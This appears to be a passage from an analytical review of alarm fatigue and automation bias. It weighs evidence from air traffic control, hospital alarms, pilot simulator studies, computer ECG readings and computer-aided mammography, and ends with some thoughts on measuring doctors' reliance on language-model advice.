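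Getty's results give no reason to expect a cry-wolf effect at these facilities. Even at the worst of the five, 42 per cent of alerts were true, and Getty's participants still responded quickly when only 39 per cent were true. The radar study therefore conflicts with some laboratory results but not with Getty's.

### What controllers said on the radio

Allendoerfer and colleagues began their study after controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts in two incidents in early 2006, a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. The National Transportation Safety Board had also investigated 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 and concluded that in each one controllers had either not noticed an alert or not taken appropriate action.

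The researchers obtained voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and at terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. They looked for anything a controller had said to a pilot or another controller that addressed the conflict. Controllers responded to 38 per cent of the alerts at en route centres and 56 per cent at terminal facilities. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response, 67 per cent received it before the alert sounded.

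Some of these early responses may have been routine. Of the 125 initial instructions to change course, height, speed or route, the researchers judged only 18 to be clearly about the conflict. But controllers also warned the pilots of 357 aircraft about other traffic, and they gave 245 of these warnings before the alert, so in those cases they must have already seen the other aircraft.

The radar study probably makes controllers look less responsive than they are, because a spoken warning leaves no trace on radar. In these recordings, controllers warned 91 per cent of the aircraft that received a response, but gave only 32 per cent an instruction that could have changed their path. The two studies may not be independent, because both included five facilities that handle en route traffic and Wickens commented on the FAA study's data analysis.

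Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary, compared with 47 per cent in the radar study. Their estimate is higher mainly because it includes true alerts about conflicts that controllers were already handling. At en route centres, controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of alerts and had acted before the alert in about two thirds of the other 38 per cent, which gives a total of about 87 per cent.

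In their FAA study, Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many unnecessary alerts may desensitize controllers, and they recommend making their reduction a top priority. They base the warning on research in other fields and acknowledge that their own data do not show how nuisance alerts affected controllers' performance. When controllers first responded after an alert rather than before it, they typically took more than a minute. This could be a sign of desensitization, but they may also have been waiting sensibly to see whether the conflict would resolve itself. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change, although the system might do more to help with conflicts that are hard to visualize.

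None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the study's larger sample led to an official error or deviation. By the rule of three, such a failure could follow up to about one alert in 500, so this result is compatible with the accidents that prompted the study. According to Manzey and colleagues, analyses by Bliss (2003) and others suggest that inappropriate responses to alarms contributed to a significant number of incidents and accidents in aviation and process control. But a failure to respond does not prove that earlier false alerts caused it.

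False alerts can also do harm that response-time measures do not capture. During one accident investigation, the Safety Board found that somebody at an air traffic facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Someone who muffles an alarm may keep themselves and their colleagues from hearing it, which is a different problem from responding to it slowly.

### Two true alerts in eleven months

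False alerts were far more common in West African upper airspace than at any of the American facilities. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review all 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Only two were true, so 99.4 per cent were false (the paper gives 99.9 per cent in one place and 99.99 in another).

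In 229 cases the alert involved only one aircraft. The system had failed to combine the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft transmitted, so it displayed two aircraft and warned of a collision between them. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. The remaining 57 involved two aircraft, but 55 of these pairs were far enough apart.

Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload. Seven said they usually inhibited the alerts, while the other 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. The seven who inhibited alerts may have stopped treating them as useful, as one would predict from the laboratory claim. But survey answers are weak evidence of what controllers do when two aircraft are about to collide.

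Diack and colleagues did not measure how controllers responded to true alerts, and the two that occurred would have been too few to show much. Even if controllers had responded perfectly to both, the data would be compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 78 per cent. No incidents occurred, but the controllers also had other, more accurate tools that warned them earlier of possible conflicts.

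The 315 alerts amount to slightly less than one a day for the whole airspace. Researchers usually report false alerts as a share of all alerts, but a controller who hears a false alert once a week may respond differently from a nurse who hears one every few minutes.

### Alarms in hospitals

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which hospital nurses in intensive care had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. It also cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of alarms from patient monitors were false, but *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3 per cent were false.

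The definition of a false alarm probably explains much of this gap. A patient's oxygen level may drop and recover within seconds. The monitor has measured it correctly, so the alarm is valid, but the nurse has nothing to do. Hospital researchers call this a non-actionable alarm. The share of non-actionable alarms is probably the better measure for the cry-wolf effect, because to a nurse a correct but pointless alarm is much the same as a false one.

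Nurses often respond poorly to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before an intervention to improve alarm management and to 46.9 per cent afterwards. The ineffective responses included delays and silencing an alarm without investigating it. These figures alone do not show a cry-wolf effect. To show one, researchers would have to compare nurses who had recently heard many false alarms with nurses who had heard few.

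The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* offers more direct support. Of the 48 studies of alerts it covered, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some of the studies linked frequent unhelpful alerts to reduced responsiveness, and in some cases staff deliberately disabled alarms. The laboratory effect therefore seems to run in the same direction in hospitals, but its size there is unclear, partly because studies define false alarms and responses differently.

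Measuring a nurse's response has some of the same problems as measuring a controller's. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a neonatal unit with private rooms, where cameras took a picture every five seconds. Nurses were already in the room for 35 per cent of critical alarms, and their care of the infant had probably triggered many of these. Counting their presence as a fast response would overstate their compliance, because they had not come in response to the alarm.

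A doctor may wrongly override a drug alert for reasons other than desensitization to earlier ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. Cognitive overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, while desensitization comes from repeated exposure to the same alert. Desensitization should make a doctor less likely to accept a particular alert over the months, even if the workload stays constant. Overload should make the doctor accept fewer alerts on busy days, including new ones.

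Only desensitization is a cry-wolf effect in the strict sense, and a hospital would need a different remedy for it than for overload. Desensitized doctors need to see the same useless warning less often, whereas reducing other work could help overloaded doctors.

### Whether people can see the hazard for themselves

The cry-wolf effect is clear in some experiments and probably occurs in hospitals, but the radar study found no sign of it. A possible explanation is that false alerts do most damage where people depend on the alarm to know about a hazard, as a nurse in the corridor does when a patient is behind a closed door. They may do much less damage where people can see the hazard themselves, as an air traffic controller can by looking at the two aircraft on the screen.

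Manzey and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence for this explanation, because they varied whether people could check the alarm and kept the rest of the task largely the same. The journal version of the radar study also gives it some support, since controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less when a conflict was hard to visualise. The same controllers therefore treated alerts differently depending on how well they could judge the danger themselves. In an interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant similarly said that staff didn't rely on their record system's poor alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved".

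But seeing the hazard could protect people in two ways. Controllers may check every alert against the radar picture and act on the true ones, or they may ignore alerts and find nearly all conflicts on their own. Either way, they would respond to most true conflicts, which would produce the radar study's result. The two behaviors would lead to different responses only when a controller had overlooked a conflict before the alert sounded, which is when the alert is needed. A controller who ignores alerts would then show a severe cry-wolf effect that hundreds of ordinary alerts had not revealed. Manzey and colleagues' participants did check alerts, but the field data do not show whether controllers do.

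Other factors could also explain the difference between controllers and students. The American facilities had a fairly high share of true alerts, a collision is much worse than losing a bonus, and FAA rules require controllers to evaluate each conflict alert "without delay". Any of these might keep controllers responsive even if they could not see the hazard. The first does not apply to the West African alerts, because so few of them were true, but they include too few true conflicts to settle the matter.

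Several kinds of data could refute the explanation:

- Air traffic records in which controllers respond more slowly to true alerts at facilities with more false ones, even for conflicts that are easy to see on the screen and at similar workloads.
- Hospital recordings in which recent false alarms slow nurses who can see the patient just as much as nurses who cannot. Researchers would have to measure how long a nurse takes to check the patient or treat the problem, since a nurse beside the bed has no distance to walk.
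- Records from a workplace where people cannot check the alarm in any other way, such as one with remote smoke detectors, showing that they respond equally well whether most alarms are true or most are false. The stakes would have to be similar in both cases, because high stakes alone could explain the result.

Repairing a faulty alarm system would also allow researchers to test this explanation. If the West African centre stopped its system from displaying one aircraft as two, about four fifths of its alerts would disappear. Researchers could test the same controllers in a simulator before the repair and some months after it, using conflicts that the controllers had not yet noticed when the alert sounded. Half of these conflicts would be easy to see on the screen once a controller looked, and half would be hard to judge. If the explanation is right, controllers should improve after the repair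 mainly on the hard conflicts. If they improved just as much on the easy ones, being able to see the hazard would not have protected them from the effects of the false alerts.

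## Acceptance of wrong automated advice

The conflict alert in air traffic control only points out two aircraft, and the controller decides what to do about them. Other systems recommend an action or a diagnosis. A cockpit display may report an engine fire, for which the crew has a standard drill, and an electrocardiogram machine may print the name of a heart condition above the tracing. Someone who follows such advice when it is wrong makes a commission error, and may cause harm that they would not have caused without it.

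### Students with a fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured both commission and omission errors. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed certain points on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

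The experiment had 100 scored events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 events, no instructions for six and wrong instructions for six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the same screen.

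The commission rate has no direct comparison because the unaided students had no advice to follow or reject. But their totals imply that they scored nearly full marks on the 12 events for which the aid gave no advice or wrong advice. They seldom pressed a wrong button, so the aid was probably responsible for almost all of the 65 per cent.

The 3 per cent baseline for omissions is harder to interpret, because the unaided students responded correctly to only 82 per cent of the other 88 events. The scoring may explain part of this gap, since any response to the six unannounced events counted as noticing, even a wrong one. If those six events were also unusually easy to see, people without an aid would normally miss more than 3 per cent, and the aid's true effect on omissions would be smaller than 38 percentage points.

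People also varied widely around the averages. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, 18 followed at least five of the six wrong instructions, while three followed one or none.

The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 94 per cent, so excessive faith in its accuracy does not explain the errors. Those who thought it was wrong more often tended to follow fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). Their suspicion may have made them check the instructions, or they may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes because they were already checking.

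Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with the students' feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. But the students reported this feeling only after the sessions, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

In Skitka's study, students with the aid steered no more accurately than the others, and they found the experiment just as difficult. This fits poorly with the idea that people neglect automated tasks to give more attention to manual ones, although a modest improvement in steering could have gone undetected.

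### The false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Simulated flights gave the pilots opportunities for both kinds of error. The best-known event was a false engine fire, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that a real engine fire would show on five indicators besides the message on the crew alerting display.

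When the false message appeared, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These results do not show that pilots are more obedient than students, although nearly all the pilots followed this message and students followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions. The students' figure is an average over six undramatic events, whereas the pilots faced one possible emergency. Shutting down one engine of a four-engine aircraft is also usually less dangerous than letting a fire burn, so an uncertain pilot has some reason to act. The pilots' own answers are evidence against this explanation, but they gave those answers without a fire message in front of them.

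The simulator may also have exaggerated the effect, because a fire warning in training normally means that the instructor has simulated a fire. A pilot in real operations has more reason to suspect a faulty sensor. But the researchers had reminded these pilots of the other indicators shortly beforehand, which should have made them more likely to check than on an ordinary flight.

Aviation Today also mentions an experiment by other researchers that compared two kinds of checklist. An engine was shut down by 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists and 75 per cent of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. This experiment is more useful than the false fire case because it has a group without the automation. But the article does not give the number of crews. If each group had only four, the percentages would represent one crew and three crews.

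### Memories of missing evidence

Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. So a pilot who had acted on the message alone could sincerely report having confirmed it.

This could happen in at least two ways. A pilot may never have looked at the other indicators and later reconstructed the event from what a fire usually looks like. Or the pilot may have glanced at them expecting a fire and seen what he or she expected. Dismukes and Berman suggested a similar explanation for pilots who look straight at a wrongly set switch and see it in its usual position.

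A rule that pilots must look at a second indicator could help those who never looked, but it would do little for those who looked and misread what they saw. Researchers could use eye tracking to tell the two groups apart, as long as they also recorded what the pilots believed they had seen.

A third possibility is that pilots see the contrary evidence correctly but decide that the computer is more likely to be right. Skitka investigated this in later studies using written scenarios that made the automated and other information equally noticeable. If people still favour the computer then, a failure to look cannot be the whole explanation.

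### Accountability and a second person

Professional pilots are accountable for their decisions in a way that students in an experiment are not, which might make them less likely to accept wrong automated advice. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

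In the study of pilots that included the false fire, those who felt more accountable checked better, but this may simply be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. The researchers also tried to create accountability, but their attempt had no significant effect on performance. An airline therefore cannot count on reducing errors by reminding its crews of their responsibility.

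Airliners also carry a second pilot, who might notice what the first overlooks, but people often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Those groups presumably lacked the assigned roles and training in checking each other that airline crews have, so the result may exaggerate the problem for crews. Even so, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias can affect teams.

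### Wrong advice in incident reports

According to Mosier and colleagues, pilots' own reports contain both kinds of error. This confirms that automation bias occurs outside experiments, but the reports cannot be used to calculate a rate to compare with the students' 65 per cent, because they omit most of the wrong advice that pilots rejected.

Reports may also be misleading about which error is more common. Pilots often find out about an omission error afterward. If the automation fails to level the aircraft off and nobody notices, the aircraft flies past its assigned altitude and a controller calls the crew. The offer of immunity then gives the pilots a reason to report the error.

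A commission error can stay hidden. Suppose the flight computer has the wrong wind data and recommends a higher altitude to save fuel. The crew accepts, and the aircraft burns 200 kilograms more fuel than it would have lower down. The crew never learns how much the lower altitude would have used, so they have nothing to report. The main exceptions are dramatic actions such as shutting down an engine, which the crew has to explain whatever happens next.

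False memories can also hide commission errors in reports. A pilot who shut down an engine because of one false message might write that several instruments had indicated a fire. An analyst would then reasonably classify the event as an equipment failure rather than automation bias. A low share of commission errors in the reports is therefore poor evidence that such errors are rare.

The FAA working group's figures for overconfidence in automation cannot correct the imbalance, because they do not separate pilots who followed wrong advice from those who didn't notice that advice was missing.

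### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

Medicine has better records of wrong advice. An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Software in the machine often prints a suggested diagnosis on it, and a specialist can later check the diagnosis against the same tracing.

Atrial fibrillation and the related atrial flutter are abnormal heart rhythms that raise the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat patients who have them with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. A false diagnosis can therefore expose a healthy person to this risk for no benefit.

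*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers primary care in a Swedish region. The software diagnosed one of the two conditions in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had.

The measured size of the problem depends on the denominator. The student experiment included 94 instructions, six of them wrong, so its results can be compared on the same basis.

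| Measure | Students | Swedish doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was wrong | 6 of 94 (6%) | 89 of 988 (9%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, as a share of wrong advice | 65% | 40% |
| Wrong advice accepted, as a share of all advice | 4.2% | 3.6% |

Accepted wrong advice made up almost the same share of all advice in the two settings, but this is a coincidence. The doctors rejected more of the errors, but their software made relatively more of them. Only the share of wrong advice that people accept measures how they respond to it, and by that measure the doctors did better (95 per cent confidence interval about 30 to 51 per cent). The share of all advice is more useful to a clinic that wants to know how many patients are at risk.

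"Accepted" means something slightly different in each column. A student accepted an instruction by pressing a button. The Swedish study relied on patient records, so a doctor who recognised an error without writing it down could have counted as accepting it. Inappropriate treatment with anticoagulants is firmer evidence of acceptance, and only 12 of the 89 patients (13 per cent) received it. But that figure probably understates acceptance, because a doctor can believe a diagnosis and still have a reason not to prescribe the drug.

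The study also lacks a group of doctors who read the same tracings without the software's diagnosis. The students could trust their gauges completely, whereas an ECG takes skill to read and some tracings are ambiguous. If doctors working alone would have diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 15 of the 89 patients, the software would have caused only 21 of the 36 uncorrected errors. An experiment that gives doctors the same tracings with and without the wrong diagnosis can separate the errors the software causes from those doctors would make anyway.

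The direction of the laboratory result therefore seems to hold in these clinics, since it is unlikely that doctors would have made all 36 errors unaided. The size of the software's effect cannot be measured from the records. They also contain no data on omission errors, because the researchers started with patients in whom the software had found something. To count omissions, specialists would have to reread a sample of the tracings that the software had classified as normal.

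Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* did not trust computer readings of ECGs, so one might expect doctors to accept wrong readings less often. One clinician called the readings "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned during their training to ignore them. The software can trouble even those who reject its advice. One clinician recalled a machine that reported a serious kind of heart attack, which the clinician could not find on the tracing.

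They were a different group from the Swedish doctors and may have used different software. But the pilots who saw the false fire message also said they would not rely on a single message, just after nearly all of them had relied on one.

### The benefit of advice and the harm of wrong advice

These error rates do not show that people would be better off without the advice. In Skitka's report, students with the aid did better on average than those without it.

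| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 with wrong or missing advice | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(The middle row is the last row minus the first.) Students gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it was wrong or silent. A student who followed the aid every time without checking would have scored 88, so the students' own judgement added less than one point to that score.

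Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. It improved performance by about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right, and reduced it by about 0.52 when it was wrong. If these figures stayed the same, the aid would no longer improve performance overall once it failed on about 20 per cent of events. In practice, people would probably check a worse aid more often, which would raise that limit.

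The calculation also weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake caused by wrong or missing advice did more than 1.8 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the aid would do more harm than good even at its actual reliability.

The Swedish figures measure only the software's harm. The software was right about 899 patients, but nobody recorded how many of them the doctors would have missed without it. If the doctors would have missed 5 per cent, the software led to correct diagnoses for about 45 people, compared with 36 uncorrected errors. To decide whether to switch it off, a clinic would then have to weigh the strokes prevented against the bleeding caused.

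The same distinction applies when doctors consult language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, about patients. Researchers can deliberately put errors into a model's advice and count how many doctors follow the wrong advice, or they can compare real consultations with and without the model. The two methods could lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool.

Suppose that doctors make the wrong decision in 20 per cent of cases on their own, 10 per cent after correct advice from a model and 60 per cent after wrong advice. In a clinic where 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, the model prevents 95 errors per 1,000 patients and causes 20, a net gain of 75. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, the same model prevents 50 errors per 1,000 cases and causes 200. The clinic would be right to keep the model, even though the experiment correctly showed that wrong advice is dangerous.

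Errors that researchers insert deliberately may also differ from those that a model makes by itself. A model may go wrong mostly in difficult cases, where the doctor would often have been wrong too. Its wrong advice then causes fewer additional errors than the experiment suggests, but the doctor is also less able to notice that the advice is wrong. Inserted errors could be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, depending on how the researchers chose them.

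Acceptance of a language model's advice is also harder to score. An ECG machine prints a short diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. A language model may write several paragraphs that contain a correct diagnosis, an unnecessary test and the wrong dose of a drug. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis but changes the dose has followed only part of the advice. The model may also leave out a possible disease, and the doctor may then stop considering it. A record of accepted recommendations would not reveal this omission error.

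A clinic could measure both the benefit and the harm of a model's advice by having doctors write down a provisional decision before seeing it. Independent reviewers who did not know the model's recommendation could then judge the decisions made before and after. Changes from wrong to right would count as benefit, and changes from right to wrong as harm. However, doctors who have already committed to a decision may be less easily swayed than those who read the advice first, so the clinic would also need a comparison group that used the model in the ordinary way.

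## Computer aids for reading medical images

The Swedish records could not show how many of the wrong ECG diagnoses doctors would have made on their own. Breast cancer screening allows a better comparison, because radiologists have read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with and without computer aids, in both experiments and ordinary clinics. It also becomes clear within a year or two which women had cancer.

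A radiologist who suspects cancer recalls the woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and specificity is the share of healthy women who are not. The recall rate is the share of all the women who are recalled. Most recalls are false alarms because so few of the women have cancer.

### Marks on mammograms

The older aids, known as computer-aided detection or CAD, mark areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. Radiologists should study the images first and then decide whether any marks deserve attention. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998.

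In an early reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had interval cancers (cancers found between screenings). The radiologists recalled 32.2 per cent of the cancers without CAD and 42.1 per cent with it, while their recall of healthy women rose from 16.9 to 23.9 per cent.

A radiologist can find more cancers just by recalling more women, so the extra ten percentage points of sensitivity do not by themselves show that CAD improved accuracy. Signal detection theory separates a lower threshold for recall from a gain in accuracy. It assumes that the suspiciousness of images follows one bell curve for healthy women and another, further to the right, for women with cancer, and that the radiologist recalls everyone above some threshold. The distance between the curves is *d′* = *z*(sensitivity)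 − *z*(share of healthy women recalled), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For these radiologists *d′* was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The calculation is rough, because it pools 19 people with different thresholds, but it suggests that CAD mostly made them more willing to recall women.

Early laboratory studies measured how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms, as Lehman, Wellman and colleagues point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). A correct mark helps only if the radiologist can pick it out from the false ones. In the study with 19 radiologists, the software placed about 21 marks for each cancer it found. In routine screening, where cancer is much rarer, a radiologist must consider about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer marked, according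 to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Radiologists in a clinic therefore have good reason to dismiss nearly every mark, and may dismiss the true ones too.

### Cancers the software did not mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) examined what happens when the software misses a cancer. They gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half with cancer, together with the output of a CAD system. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the system failed to mark correctly (20 of the 30). The readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same images, without CAD, to 19 other readers to find out whether the cases were too hard.

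| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women without marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. But after the researchers set those six aside, readers with CAD still recalled only 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54 per cent for readers without it.

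Readers were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The group with CAD included more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), so lack of expertise is unlikely to explain its poor results. However, this group also did somewhat worse on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, which CAD errors cannot explain. That difference was not statistically significant.

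A difference in threshold may account for part of the gap. Overall, readers with CAD found 52 per cent of the cancers and recalled 10 per cent of the healthy women, while readers without it found 68 per cent and recalled 14 per cent. By the bell-curve model, readers with CAD would have found about 60 per cent of the cancers if they had also recalled 14 per cent of the healthy women. But the software may have led readers to set a higher threshold. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers sometimes noticed an abnormality but took the lack of a mark as reassurance that it was harmless. Others may have stopped searching too soon, and both mistakes would be omission errors.

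The readers also had no warning that the software would perform so badly. They had used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers, and now it missed two thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when an aid deteriorates without their knowledge, which could happen in a clinic after a change of equipment or patients.

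Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from the earlier trial, which had found no significant effect of CAD on average, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Fifty readers had each read the same 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) for the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder ones.

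This pattern makes sense, because software can keep a reader from recalling a hard cancer only if that reader would have recalled it without help. But the researchers separated easy cancers from hard ones, and better readers from worse ones, after seeing the data. Some of the six best readers may have been lucky when they read without CAD, in which case they would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this because readers' skill did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity, but the p value was 0.08, so this is rather weak evidence against luck.

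### Routine practice in the United States

Fenton and colleagues compared 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. The study covered 429,345 mammograms and 2,351 women with breast cancer. Specificity at the seven facilities fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service from the journal's publisher. NIH reported that CAD led to 32 per cent more recalls and 20 per cent more biopsies, with no clear effect on the early detection of cancer. The researchers estimated that 156 healthy women had to come back for tests for each additional cancer that CAD helped to find.

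Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that many radiologists rejected these findings and criticised the study's design, although prominent ones agreed that misuse of CAD was a problem. A study by Gromet the following year was more favourable, finding that a single reader with CAD had higher sensitivity and only a slightly higher recall rate, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. A fair objection to Fenton's study is that the radiologists were still getting used to the software.

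Lehman and colleagues tested that objection with newer, digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 readings with CAD and 129,807 without it, made by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. CAD improved only the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue. The recall rate was 8.7 per cent with CAD and 9.1 per cent without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit.

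| Study | Sensitivity without and with CAD | Healthy women recalled without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reader study with 19 radiologists | 32.2%, 42.1% | 16.9%, 23.9% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 68%, 52% | 14%, 10% |
| Fenton and colleagues | No clear change | 9.8%, 12.8% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3%, 85.3% | 8.6%, 8.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, radiologists who read both ways | 89.6%, 83.3% | 10.4%, 9.3% |

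The early gain in sensitivity did not appear in the clinics in either of these large studies. The rise in false recalls appeared at Fenton's facilities but not at Lehman's. Radiologists may have learned over the years to ignore most marks, and the software and images had also changed.

The last row of the table looks most like automation bias, because it compares the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). But most of them used CAD nearly all the time. At the study's overall cancer rate, their 45,990 readings without CAD would include only about 230 cancers, so the gap of six percentage points amounts to roughly 14 cancers. These radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without, and the sites may have had different patients. Clinics may also have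 used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and similar factors where they could, and advise caution about this result.

Its size is at least plausible. Alberdi's readers lost 25 points of sensitivity on unmarked cancers. A loss of that size would lower overall sensitivity by 2.5 points if CAD leaves 10 per cent of cancers unmarked, and by 7.5 points if it leaves 30 per cent unmarked. Lehman's differences of two and six points are similar. However, Lehman did not compare marked with unmarked cancers, so the match may be a coincidence.

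The spread of CAD is poor evidence that radiologists found it useful, because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay more for it in 2002. American radiologists used CAD for less than 5 per cent of screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008. Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at more than $400 million a year. A clinic could also run the software, collect the fee and largely ignore the marks. If many did so, the registry data would understate both the benefit and the harm of using the marks.

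### Wrong ratings from a simulated AI

Current systems learn from large numbers of mammograms and are much more accurate than the older software. They can rate a whole examination as well as mark parts of it, so a radiologist may see a conclusion instead of a place to look.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how far an AI system's suggestions could mislead radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

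| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. But as with the Swedish ECGs, there were no unaided readings for comparison, so the drop of 37 to 60 points does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. The outcome was also a category on a scale, and a radiologist whose reading shifts by one category may still make the right decision about recall.

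*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. This suggests that very experienced readers resist AI errors more than Dratsch found, but the sample was small, and a false mark that an expert can recognise as normal anatomy may be easier to reject than a wrong category.

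A radiologist who changes an assessment after seeing AI output is not necessarily biased. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for such changes. When they changed a category, they said the AI had helped them notice something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. If a radiologist becomes more confident without looking at the image again, a later correction could become less likely.

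The results of such experiments also depend on how they score answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainees, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have chosen it without the AI.

### Screening programmes that use AI

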